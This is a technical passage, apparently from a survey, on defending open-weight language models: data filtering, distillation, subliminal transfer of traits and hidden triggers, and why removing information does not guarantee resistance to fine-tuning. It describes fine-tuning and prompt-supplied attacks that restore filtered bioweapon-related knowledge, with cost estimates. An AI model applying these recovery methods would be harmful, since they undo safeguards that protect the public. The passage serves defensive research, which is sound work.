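|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten text repeated after relearning | – | 41.3 | 26.8 |
| Forgotten facts recalled after relearning | – | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| Leakage across 64 sampled answers, without relearning | 96.4 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| Retained facts recalled | 55.2 | 42.6 | 41.7 |

By these figures, PARS reduces repeated text after relearning by 35% and recalled facts by 10% compared with SAM, although the paper's summary gives 61% and 19%. The leakage score of 80.6 is more serious because it comes from sampling the model's ordinary replies, without any probe or fine-tuning. Someone who asks the same question 64 times can still recover much of the forgotten knowledge.

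## Filtering, distillation and the bits an attacker must supply

Unlearning often leaves some of the unwanted knowledge in the weights. A developer can avoid this by keeping the knowledge out of training. The weights then don't contain it, so an attacker who wants the model to use that knowledge has to supply it.

Rosati and colleagues describe filtering as a channel from data to weights. Draw a safe dataset D_S and a harmful dataset D_H independently, filter the harmful one, and train on whatever is left:

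D_H → filtered data → W

If the filter removes all of D_H, training uses only D_S and random choices independent of D_H, so I(D_H; W) = 0 by the data processing inequality. This holds for any loss function and needs no added noise, because the filtered model is the retrained model that unlearning is meant to approximate.

### The attacker's share

Let Y be a secret of n random bits, and let Z again stand for everything the attacker brings. To recover Y completely, the attacker needs n bits from the weights and Z together, so the accounting identity sets a minimum for the attacker's share:

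I(Y; Z | W) ≥ n − I(Y; W)

If a filter keeps a ten-page document of 30,000 random bits out of training, an attacker must supply all 30,000 bits to get the model to reproduce it. Partial success requires fewer bits. Answering 1,000 random yes-or-no questions with 90% average accuracy requires at least 531 bits of information about the answers, so if the weights hold 100 of those bits, the attacker must supply at least 431.

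Real filters miss some copies of a document. Suppose 100 copies are scattered across the web and a filter catches each one independently with probability 99%. At least one copy gets through 63% of the time, and the training data contains an average of about 19,000 bits of information about the document. A model may not memorize a document from a single copy, but the developer can no longer assume that I(Y; W) is zero.

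Even a perfect filter protects only against people who lack the missing data. Thirty thousand bits fit in a file of less than four kilobytes, so an attacker who can find the document in a public library can easily supply the minimum. That minimum gives a developer almost all the protection they could want when nobody outside one laboratory has the document.

The calculation can't be done for skills because there is no n to put into the formula. As Rosati and colleagues point out, I(D_H; W) measures dependence on one particular random sample of harmful documents. The safe data can be independent of that sample and still teach much of the same task, so an attacker may have to supply very little information.

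Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured how much models still learn about a subject when data on it are removed from training. They trained models on protein sequences with and without viral proteins, and tested how well each model ranked the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the rank correlation with laboratory results on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for filtered ones. The filtered models therefore improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, without any viral proteins in their training data. On non-viral proteins, the two kinds of model improved equally.

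Fine-tuning can quickly restore a subject that was filtered out of a model's training data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the fifth of a web corpus that a classifier rated most medical and trained a model with about a billion parameters on the rest. An unfiltered model of that size would have trained on some 4 billion tokens of the removed documents. The filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning on biomedical papers from PubMed to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered one.

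At roughly one bit per character, those tokens carry about half a million bits, too few to have replaced all the arbitrary facts in the removed documents. The fine-tuning probably taught the model the style and vocabulary of medical papers, which it combined with the biology it had already learned from the retained data.

Glarou and Jaggi then added a second defence. Once every 50 training steps, they took a step that raised the model's loss on a sample of the removed medical documents. Catching up with the unfiltered model then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. Perfect filtering already leaves the weights with no information about the removed documents, and the added steps make the weights depend on those documents by using them in training. The extra resistance therefore can't come from the weights containing less information about them.

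### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest detailed public test of filtering as a defence for released weights. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality, more specialized text in a stage called annealing. The filtering was meant to keep out knowledge that could stand in for the knowledge needed to make biological weapons.

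The filter has up to two stages. Another language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on dangerous biology, the forget set of the WMDP benchmark. Any training document with at least two of these terms is suspect. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the suspect documents and returns the harmless ones to the training set. O'Brien and colleagues combined the stages in two ways. The strong filter discards every suspect document throughout training. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier during annealing:

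| | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% |

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. Training for the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining data to keep the total at 550 billion tokens.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%. To test what the filtered models had failed to learn, O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a set of 1,076 questions on which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second set. On the multiple-choice set they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but better than models treated with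 circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects outside biology.

The attack then fine-tuned each model for two passes over the papers that had supplied the key terms, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. Earlier defences applied after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models gained knowledge much more slowly, and O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement in resistance at more than tenfold. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but brought back nothing in the filtered models. This is expected from the channel argument, since unrelated text can't supply the missing facts.

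The slow recovery under direct attack is harder to explain by missing information. Each of the 868 questions has four options, so a complete answer key is at most 1,736 bits, or 217 bytes. The attack used about 150 million distinct tokens, many thousands of times more data than the key contains. An attacker doesn't know the questions in advance and so can't simply supply the key, but the accounting identity clearly doesn't explain why recovery takes thousands of steps. Rosati and colleagues have since disputed that the gap between these models comes from the removed information at all.

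Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing time if the attacker already has the data. Undoing the filter on their own largest protein model cost at most about $80, because the removed viral sequences are publicly available. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps can probably continue for thousands, and suggest that the data will be the bottleneck. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and that collecting genuinely hazardous material could be harder. Filtering therefore adds roughly the cost of finding and preparing the removed data to the cost of an attack.

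An attacker can also supply the data in the prompt instead of training it into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the attack set, and asked each one with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, because they had learned to read scientific prose from the rest of their training and the abstract supplied the fact. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, and it combined well with filtering, but no defence they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues add that an attacker who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help, so the model may add little in such cases.

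Filtering has worked less well against behaviour such as toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, which a tendency doesn't require. Counting the bits an attacker must supply also supports this view. Whether a model refuses or complies is close to a single yes-or-no question, so an attacker may need to supply only a bit or so to change the answer, however carefully the developer filtered.

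O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the annealing data, using versions of the dangerous papers that a language model had rewritten with errors. The filtered models often then scored higher on the dangerous questions. They think the false papers may have tuned the models to biological concepts and so helped them guess. The false papers could also reveal the true content, because each is still a function of the original. For example, if the rewriting swapped "increases" and "decreases" throughout, a reader who discovered the rule could recover every original statement.

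### Distillation as a channel

Filtering requires a developer to sort the data before training, and then to train again if the sorting was poor. Distillation offers another way to get weights that never touched the secret. A model that already exists, the teacher, responds to many prompts, and a second model, the student, trains to give the same responses. Write X for the prompts, O for the teacher's outputs and W₀ for the student's starting weights. The student's final weights are a function of these three and some random choices, so

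I(Y; W_student) ≤ I(Y; X, O, W₀)

If the prompts and starting weights are independent of Y, the student can hold no more information about Y than the teacher's outputs do. Reisizadeh and colleagues showed that a teacher's hidden state can hold information that its last layer keeps out of the outputs. A student trained only on the outputs can't inherit that information.

The bound adds up over training. At 0.014 bits per token, as in the earlier hidden-state example, a billion tokens could carry 14 million bits, enough for hundreds of ten-page documents. Students often train on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of on one sampled token, and these probabilities can carry far more information.

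Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what remains in a model after distillation. Their main experiment used language models with 100 million parameters. The reference model learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The oracle model learned from only the English, so it represents perfect filtering. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, one starting as a copy of the reference model and the other with random weights.

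Both students matched the oracle almost exactly, so the prompts used in this test barely distinguished them. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates, and recorded the attacker's best result at each point. The student that started from the reference model learned Korean quickly, while the student with the random start learned it about as slowly as the oracle. A second experiment, which treated multiplication and division as the unwanted skills and kept addition and subtraction, had the same outcome.

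The starting weights explain the difference. The reference model's weights depend on the Korean data, and training it to imitate the oracle's outputs changed those weights without removing all the information in them. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in image classifiers. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten images was around 50%, and fine-tuning on only the retained images raised it to nearly 100%. A classifier can label some unseen images correctly by generalizing, but a recovery this large suggests that the weights still held information about the forgotten images.

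A developer has no oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted skill in the teacher with each of three standard unlearning methods, then distilled the result into a student with random weights. The students relearned the skill much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Students were less resistant to relearning when unlearning had worked poorly on their teachers. In the arithmetic test, the least resistant student came from a teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best unlearning method.

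The inequality doesn't by itself guarantee this result. Lee and colleagues distilled on unlabelled pretraining text, which in the language experiment includes the Korean documents, so the prompts X contain the information the student is supposed to lack. The student is protected because it trains to copy a teacher whose predictions for Korean text are useless, so training does not reward it for learning from that text. Their tests support this account of training, but no theorem ensures that it holds.

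Starting from random weights costs almost as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model, a method they call UNDO:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

The student starts as an exact copy at α = 0 and from scratch at α = β = 1. More damage made the student more resistant but took longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

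The damage can leave much of the information in the weights. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the settings for the main comparison with other methods, the unlearned weights shrink to 40% of their size and the added noise is 6% the size of ordinary random weights. If trained and random weights are about equally large, the formula for noisy weights gives a ceiling of 2.7 bits per weight, or about 270 million bits for the whole model. A test on WMDP questions used α = 0.25 and no noise, which only multiplies every weight by 0.75, and anyone could undo that by dividing. Any loss of information must then happen during the distillation that follows, so relearning tests are the only evidence of it.

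The WMDP test used Gemma-2-2B, a public model with 2 billion parameters. UNDO slowed relearning of both biology and computer security under all the attacks tried, but it lowered scores on a broad test of academic knowledge by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

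In a later essay, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, Lee is pessimistic about unlearning in general. Weights that help with one skill usually support many others, so removing the skill means rebuilding much of the network, and Lee doubts that any method will do this with little compute. Lee considers heavy damage to the network necessary but not sufficient for robust removal.

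### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed why reading the teacher's outputs and deleting anything that mentions the secret can fail to close the channel. As *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Researchers call this subliminal learning. It worked when teacher and student shared a base model and failed when they had different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

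Numbers can carry information about owls without mentioning them if a teacher's owl-related trait changes how often each number appears. Suppose a hidden yes-or-no trait shifts the share of even numbers in the teacher's output from 49.5% to 50.5%. One number carries only 0.00007 bit about the trait, and no reader would notice anything odd. But someone who counts the even numbers among 100,000 can identify the trait with 99.9% accuracy.

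Something close to this happens in real models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a biased teacher's number sequences with random ones that kept only the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. The random sequences still passed on 40–92% of the preference in three versions of a small model called Pythia, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models. In other experiments, transfer depended on the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and it mostly disappeared when training skipped those positions (Schrodi and colleagues, cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 2026).

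Preferences are simple, and a system prompt can produce them too. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a skill could pass through the same channel. They generated a small neural network with 420 random parameters and fine-tuned a teacher on 50,000 examples until it could predict the network's outputs. The teacher then wrote lists of words and answered general questions. They removed all digits and every word connected with the task from this text, then trained a student from the same base model on what remained.

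The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, and the student's explained 38%. The best linear formula explains only 27%, even with direct access to examples. Because the network's parameters were random, neither the student's starting weights nor its prompts could have contained them, so the information must have come through the teacher's filtered responses.

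Whether the student learned the function depended on how much information it received from the teacher. It succeeded only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. When it trained on sampled text alone, it learned to answer with four numbers but did no better than always giving the average. Other traits did transfer through sampled text. A model that counted letters correctly 27.3% of the time reached 59.8% after training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred part of a hidden trigger, which made the student answer in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never on prompts with a man's.

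A shared base model can act much like the key to a one-time pad. The teacher's outputs depend on both the trait and the base model, so they may look random to an auditor who lacks the base model but still give information about the trait to a student built from it. In symbols, I(Y; O | W₀) can be larger than I(Y; O). Random starting weights unrelated to the teacher can't act as a key, which is a reason to distil into a fresh model. This doesn't guarantee that the trait won't transfer, because the outputs may also carry information that any student can use.

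Transfer is mostly weaker in tests where teacher and student have different starting points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues tested more thoroughly, training many students and counting those whose preference exceeded that of every control. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median increase of 35 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. When the two differed in both initial weights and data order, 19% passed, and the median increase among them was 0.8 points. The largest increase was 61 points, so strong transfer from a different starting point is rare but possible.

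UNDO meets both conditions that favour subliminal learning, because its student starts from a damaged copy of the teacher and trains on the teacher's full probabilities. In Lee and colleagues' tests, anything the student picked up this way was not enough to make relearning fast at high levels of damage. A developer worried about a hidden trigger or a disposition to cheat would still need to test for those directly.

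### Eliciting or teaching

When fine-tuning makes a model good at a task, the model may have already had the ability in its weights, or it may have learned it from the fine-tuning data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes to tell the two apart by counting the bits that a model absorbs from that data.

As in Hinton and van Camp's message, a sender knows the answers to a set of questions and a receiver has only the questions. Here both start with the same model and train it in the same way. The sender transmits the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions. An answer to which the model assigns probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows as p falls. Both then train on that answer and move on to the next. The total number of bits sent is the description length of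 the answers.

Some of that cost never buys any understanding. If part of each answer is pure chance, the trained model will be just as surprised by new examples. Excess description length, or EDL, subtracts this remainder:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ under the weights just before training on it, summed over all n examples. L_test(θ*) is the average loss on a new example under the final weights. If the answers are random and have no pattern that carries over to new questions, the two terms cancel on average and EDL is zero, however thoroughly the model memorizes the answers.

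Take a quiz with 100 arbitrary yes-or-no questions, and test on questions drawn from the same 100. One model knows all the answers, but can't tell whether the quiz wants them straight or reversed. The first example costs 1 bit and settles the matter, so every later example is free and EDL stays at 1 bit. Another model knows none of the answers and learns each one from a single example. After k different examples it has paid k bits, and a test question still costs 1 − k/100 bits on average. Its EDL is therefore k − k(1 − k/100) = k²/100:

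| Examples seen | EDL if the model knows the answers | Per example | EDL if it does not | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.1 |
| 50 | 1 bit | 0.02 | 25 bits | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.01 | 100 bits | 1 |

After ten examples, EDL is the same for both models, although the first now answers everything correctly and the second still has 90 answers to learn. The models differ in how much performance they gain per bit and in what happens as the data grow. Donoway and colleagues find the same contrast in general. When fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has, EDL per example falls steadily. When it teaches a new one, EDL per example can rise for a while, because the early lessons improve performance only once the model has enough of them.

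On average, a yes-or-no label can't carry more information about which rule governs the data than the label's entropy, which is at most 1 bit. Their explanation that such a label can carry many bits needs correcting, because that is true only of rare, surprising labels, which can rule out most candidates at once. Their own formal result includes the entropy cap. A small number of labels can unlock a broad ability only if the model already has most of it.

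The average description length can also be used in the accounting identity. It is at least as large as the information that the attacker's answers add to the weights, because no code can be shorter on average than the entropy of what it transmits. This assumes that the questions themselves reveal nothing. Suppose fine-tuning on answers with a description length of 10 bits lets a model answer 1,000 random yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy. That performance takes at least 531 bits, so the original weights must have held at least 521 of them. For this purpose a tester should use the full description length rather than EDL, because the part that EDL subtracts might still contain information about the secret.

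*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applies EDL to real models on arithmetic, reading, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Models needed orders of magnitude less information to reach comparable performance when they already had the ability than when they had to learn it through fine-tuning. In some cases, a single example was enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance.

Prior knowledge can move a task from one group to the other. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model to multiply in one notation cut the information it needed for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100. Related material left in a filtered model's training data can likewise reduce the information an attacker must supply.

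### How few parameters elicitation needs

Another way to limit what fine-tuning can teach is to let it change very few weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* varies the number of trainable weights and measures how much of the gap between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model each run closes. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap, but closing 95% of it takes thousands to tens of thousands. A logistic curve fits the results across tasks, model sizes and model families.

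The file-size argument turns these counts into bits. If the attacker picks the parameters at random before seeing any data, and each takes 16 bits to store, then 100 of them can carry at most 1,600 bits from the fine-tuning data. A model that gains half of its missing performance this way can't have learned a large body of arbitrary facts from that data. Most of the ability it shows must have been in the original weights or follow from what was there.

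With 10,000 parameters the limit is 160,000 bits, enough for five ten-page documents. Closing 95% of the gap with that many parameters is therefore weaker evidence of where the ability came from. The actual amount of information is probably far below the limit. Donoway and colleagues find that limited fine-tuning starts to lag behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter when it elicits an ability, and above 1 bit when it teaches one. They regard these thresholds as observations that no theory yet explains.

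The pattern of elicitation is good evidence that the model already had most of the capability, but the pattern of teaching is weaker evidence that it did not. EDL depends on the training algorithm, so a high value shows that one training method had to supply many bits, and a better method might need far fewer. For example, if the weights hold the encrypted ten-page document from the earlier example, ordinary fine-tuning would need about 30,000 bits to teach the model the text, while someone with the key would need only 256.

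## Why zero information does not certify tamper resistance

Counting the bits an attacker must supply shows who could restore a missing ability, but not how long it would take them. A developer about to release weights needs to know both. If fine-tuning restores the ability in a few minutes, the release is safe only from people who lack the data. It is also safe from most people who have the data if fine-tuning takes a month on a large cluster, because they will give up.

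Researchers measure this by recovery time, the number of fine-tuning updates before a released model reaches a target loss on the attacker's task. Write W_t for the weights after t updates and L for the average loss on the attacker's data:

recovery time = smallest t such that L(W_t) ≤ target loss

If the model never recovers the capability, the recovery time is infinite. Recovery time depends on the attack, including which weights the attacker trains, the step size, and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates). A certificate of tamper resistance therefore has to name a class of attacks and hold for the fastest of them.

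### Representation noising

Ordinary safety training leaves harmful knowledge in the weights, and a little fine-tuning can bring it back. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) builds a defence on the hypothesis that removing the information would make recovery slow. The method trains a model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise, while its behaviour on harmless text stays the same.

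The paper's training objective reduces the mutual information I(X; h) between the input text X and the activations h for harmful text. A theorem in the paper states that the weights with the lowest I(X; h) are also those from which fine-tuning is least likely to reach the harmful behaviour in a given time.

The first results were encouraging. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 10,000 harmful questions and scored the harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.73, and the defended model's rose only to 0.12. But they also reported that higher learning rates (larger steps) and more data could defeat the defense, and that it failed when the attacker's questions came from a different dataset.

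*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) later tested representation noising and other defences at several learning rates, using the biology questions from WMDP. At the lowest rate, a model with representation noising was still below 60% accuracy after 510 steps. At a rate ten times higher, it passed 60% after about 30 steps, compared with 20 for an undefended model.

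### Recovery in one step

A defence may be weak because the method removed too little information, but Rosati and colleagues proved in October 2026 that even complete removal does not guarantee tamper resistance.

Let X be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let the task be to predict Y = X. The model has a single weight a and predicts aX. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it predicts 0 for every input, and no readout of its predictions can beat a coin flip. The attacker then fine-tunes on any labelled examples. Since X² = 1, the loss on each one is

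½(aX − Y)² = ½(a − 1)²

The gradient is a − 1, which equals −1 at release. One step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model is then right every time.

Rosati and colleagues place *a* next to a second, useful predictor. They train the second predictor only on safe data and leave *a* at its starting value. The released weights are therefore independent of the harmful dataset, exactly as after perfect filtering, and the attack leaves the useful predictor unchanged. A bound on recovery time that depends only on mutual information must cover this model, so at zero information it can't guarantee that recovery takes more than one update.

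The example also contradicts the hope behind representation noising, which is that lowering I(X; h) makes recovery harder. The activation aX is always zero, so I(X; h) is as low as it can be, and recovery should have been hardest in this case. The 2024 theorem relied on a simplified formula for the probability of moving from one set of weights to another.

Recovery can be fast even when the task is larger. Suppose a model stores its answers to 1,000 random yes-or-no questions in 1,000 separate weights, one for each question, and all of them are zero at release. If the attacker trains on every answer at once and adds up the losses, a single step of size 1 sets all 1,000 weights correctly. The attacker must supply 1,000 bits, as the accounting identity requires, but the identity doesn't limit how many bits one update can write.

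Now let the model have two weights and predict abX. It predicts 0 for every input at both (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0), so its output carries no information about Y at either point. One gradient descent step of size 1 from (0, 1) leads to (1, 1), where the model is always right. But plain gradient descent never leaves (0, 0), because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. An unlearning method that only drives the output to zero could end at either point, and its objective would have the same value at both.

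The infinite recovery time at (0, 0) wouldn't protect anything in practice. An attacker who first nudges both weights to 0.01 gets the prediction to 96% of its correct value in seven steps.

### Same outputs, different speeds

Many sets of weights compute the same function. In the two-weight model, dividing a by 10 and multiplying b by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged and turns (0, 1) into (0, 10). With steps of size 0.01, the first step takes the prediction 1% of the way to the right answer from (0, 1) and all the way from (0, 10).

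Large networks also allow changes of this kind, and Rosati and colleagues use them to explain why information can't determine recovery time:

1. Take a fixed, reversible transformation of the weights that leaves every output unchanged.
2. The old and new weights carry the same information about any secret. Each can be computed from the other, so the data processing inequality applies in both directions.
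3. Gradient descent follows a different path from the new weights, because the gradient depends on how the weights represent the function.
4. A bound that depends only on information gives all these equivalent versions the same value, so it can't exceed the recovery time of the fastest one.

Such a bound could still be useful if every equivalent version of a model were slow. The one-step example shows that this does not hold in general, though a particular model might have no fast version.

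A developer could try to exploit the same freedom by releasing a slow version. Rosati and colleagues tested fourteen versions of a small news classifier built on top of a frozen language model. A block of zeros in the middle of the classifier made all fourteen give identical, uninformative outputs. The fastest typically passed 70% accuracy after a single update, another took about 300, and the slowest had not reached 70% after 500. But apart from one version whose gradient was exactly zero, an attacker could make every slow version follow the same training path as the fastest by raising the learning rate. The layers around the block had also trained on the same news task, so the weights contained hidden information that a limit on the weights would have detected but a limit on the outputs missed.

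Usable information, which counts only what a limited class of predictors can extract, is no better as a guide to recovery time. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news stories by topic, then made it unlearn the difference between world news and business news. Accuracy on those two topics fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, close to chance. They then measured how many updates each of three models needed to learn the distinction:

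| Model | Usable information in the last layer | Updates to recover |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 0.17 bit | 252 on average |
| Pretrained, but never trained to sort the news | – | 75 on average |
| Random weights | 0.20 bit | more than 1,000 |

The random network had slightly more usable information than the unlearned one, yet took at least four times as long. In one run, a transformation that preserved the unlearned model's outputs and usable information cut its recovery from 280 updates to 25.

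The pretrained model had never trained on this task, but it learned the task faster than the model that had learned and then unlearned it. So fast relearning, which researchers often take as a sign that information survived, may only show that general language training prepared the model well. The comparison is imperfect, since the pretrained model was also much worse at the topics the unlearned model was meant to keep.

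Deeb and Roger's test mostly avoids this problem because the tested facts are independent of those used for fine-tuning. But if fine-tuning doesn't recover the tested facts, the model may just be a version that responds slowly to fine-tuning.

### Changing the order of training

Recovery time can change even when the training data and the information in the weights stay the same. Rosati and colleagues prove this for a model with one weight, which is also its prediction. The weight starts at zero. The model trains on one harmful example, whose label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and on safe examples whose label is always 0.

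With steps of size 0.5, the harmful example moves the weight from 0 to 0.5Y, and each later safe example halves it. The weight approaches zero, but its sign still gives Y, so in exact arithmetic it always carries 1 bit.

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes on the harmful example with steps of size 0.1 until the prediction is within 0.1 of Y. This takes 16 updates if the harmful example came last in training and 22 if ten safe examples followed it. A model that never saw the harmful example also takes 22, although it carries zero bits. In this case, later training can remove the head start from the harmful example, but it can't make recovery slower than for a model that never saw it. An attacker who knew to check the sign wouldn't need to fine-tune at all.

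Rosati and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with a small language model. They inserted a fixed block of training on a target task at different points in a longer run. The later the block came, the faster the model tended to recover the task afterwards. They did not measure how much information the weights held in each case, so only the proof establishes that the order of training matters when information is equal.

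### The Deep Ignorance checkpoints

The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues asked whether the missing information was the reason. They transformed the strongly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart in a way that preserves each model's outputs and needs no further training or data. This made the filtered model faster to fine-tune and the unfiltered one slower.

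The attack trained all the weights on about 1,170 WMDP biology questions in a single pass of 293 updates. Another 100 questions served as the test. Each result is an average over three runs, which differed only in the order of the training questions, with the standard deviation after it:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on test questions | Median updates to first reach 60% in training |
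|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% ± 1.8 | 60.0% ± 2.2 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed down | 61.5% ± 7.6 | 42.7% ± 5.4 | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% ± 5.0 | 45.3% ± 4.1 | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% ± 4.4 | 54.0% ± 5.0 | 125 |

On the training questions, the faster filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. The slower unfiltered model fell behind the filtered one.

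In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the original tamper-resistance results "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". The evidence supports only their later, more careful claim that the comparison challenges the view that missing information alone explains the gap, and that their conclusion "concerns these runs and budget".

Accuracy on the training questions partly measures memorization, so accuracy on the test questions is a better measure of recovered knowledge. On the test questions, the transformation closed 8.7 of the 14.7 percentage points between the filtered and unfiltered models. With only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, which is too large to tell whether the remaining 6-point gap is real.

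The comparison is also uneven. By the argument about equivalent versions, each model should be judged by its fastest version, but Rosati and colleagues sped up only the filtered one. If the same kind of transformation also speeds up the unfiltered model, the gap could reappear.

The slowed model is also hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50% on these questions, so a test score of 42.7% after fine-tuning suggests that the attack may have damaged existing knowledge, not just added new knowledge slowly. The reanalysis also used the full set of questions, including the easily guessed ones. Always choosing the longest answer would score higher than both that 42.7% and the 45.3% that the filtered model scored as released.

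The original attack also ran about 34 times as many updates as the one in the reanalysis, and it trained on scientific papers rather than the benchmark's own questions. The reanalysis used plain gradient descent, for which Rosati and colleagues can calculate exactly how a transformation alters the path of training. Many attackers would use an optimizer that adapts the step for each weight, which might make the transformation's effect larger or smaller.

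The February 2026 tests by Rosati and colleagues give another reason not to treat the original recovery time as a fixed property of the filtered model. The model reached only 47.6% on WMDP biology after 510 steps at one learning rate, but passed 60% after about 126 steps at a rate three times higher. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between these two. Even so, 126 steps was the longest recovery time at the higher rate among the ten defended models in the comparison, nearly twice the next longest. The others all started from a different base model, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

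O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early December 2026. Their finding that unrelated Wikipedia text restored nothing still holds, because it depends on the content of the attacker's data, not on how fast the model learned. Their measurements of slow recovery also hold for the attacks they ran. But they don't show how much of the delay came from missing information, or how well the models would resist an attacker who first looked for a faster version.

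### What the information bound still covers

Zero information still limits what prompts, probes and fine-tuning on unrelated data can reveal. In the one-step example, suppose a coin flip decides whether the rule is Y = X or Y = −X, and the released weight is independent of the flip. An attacker with no labelled examples stays at 50% accuracy however long they train. One labelled example supplies the missing bit, and a single update is then enough to learn the rule.

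### What a certificate would have to bound

No guarantee about recovery time can hold against every change to the weights, because an attacker could replace the whole file with another model's weights in one update. The February paper therefore excludes attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or distil one. A guarantee has to specify what the attacker can do and show that progress within those limits is slow.

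A simple bound of this kind uses distance. If every set of weights with the target ability is at least a distance Δ from the released ones, and each update moves the weights by at most r, then

recovery time ≥ Δ / r

This holds for a loss of any shape and does not depend on information. But a developer can't force an attacker to keep r small, and an output-preserving transformation can change Δ. In the two-weight model, for example, changing the weights from (0, 1) to (0, 10) shortens the distance to the nearest perfect solution from about 0.8 to 0.1.

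Rosati and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of fine-tuning steps recovery takes, provided the loss responds strongly enough to changes in the weights throughout fine-tuning. This bound can show that a model is easy to attack, but a certificate of tamper resistance must show that no allowed attack makes fast progress at any point in the run. Measurements at release can't show this by themselves, because fine-tuning also changes how the model responds to later updates.

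Controlling the curvature of the loss comes closer to providing tamper resistance. The February paper reports that this method made ordinary fine-tuning fail across language and image models, but the paper also proves that an informed attacker can restore fast learning with resources that grow only linearly with model size.

### Measured resistance

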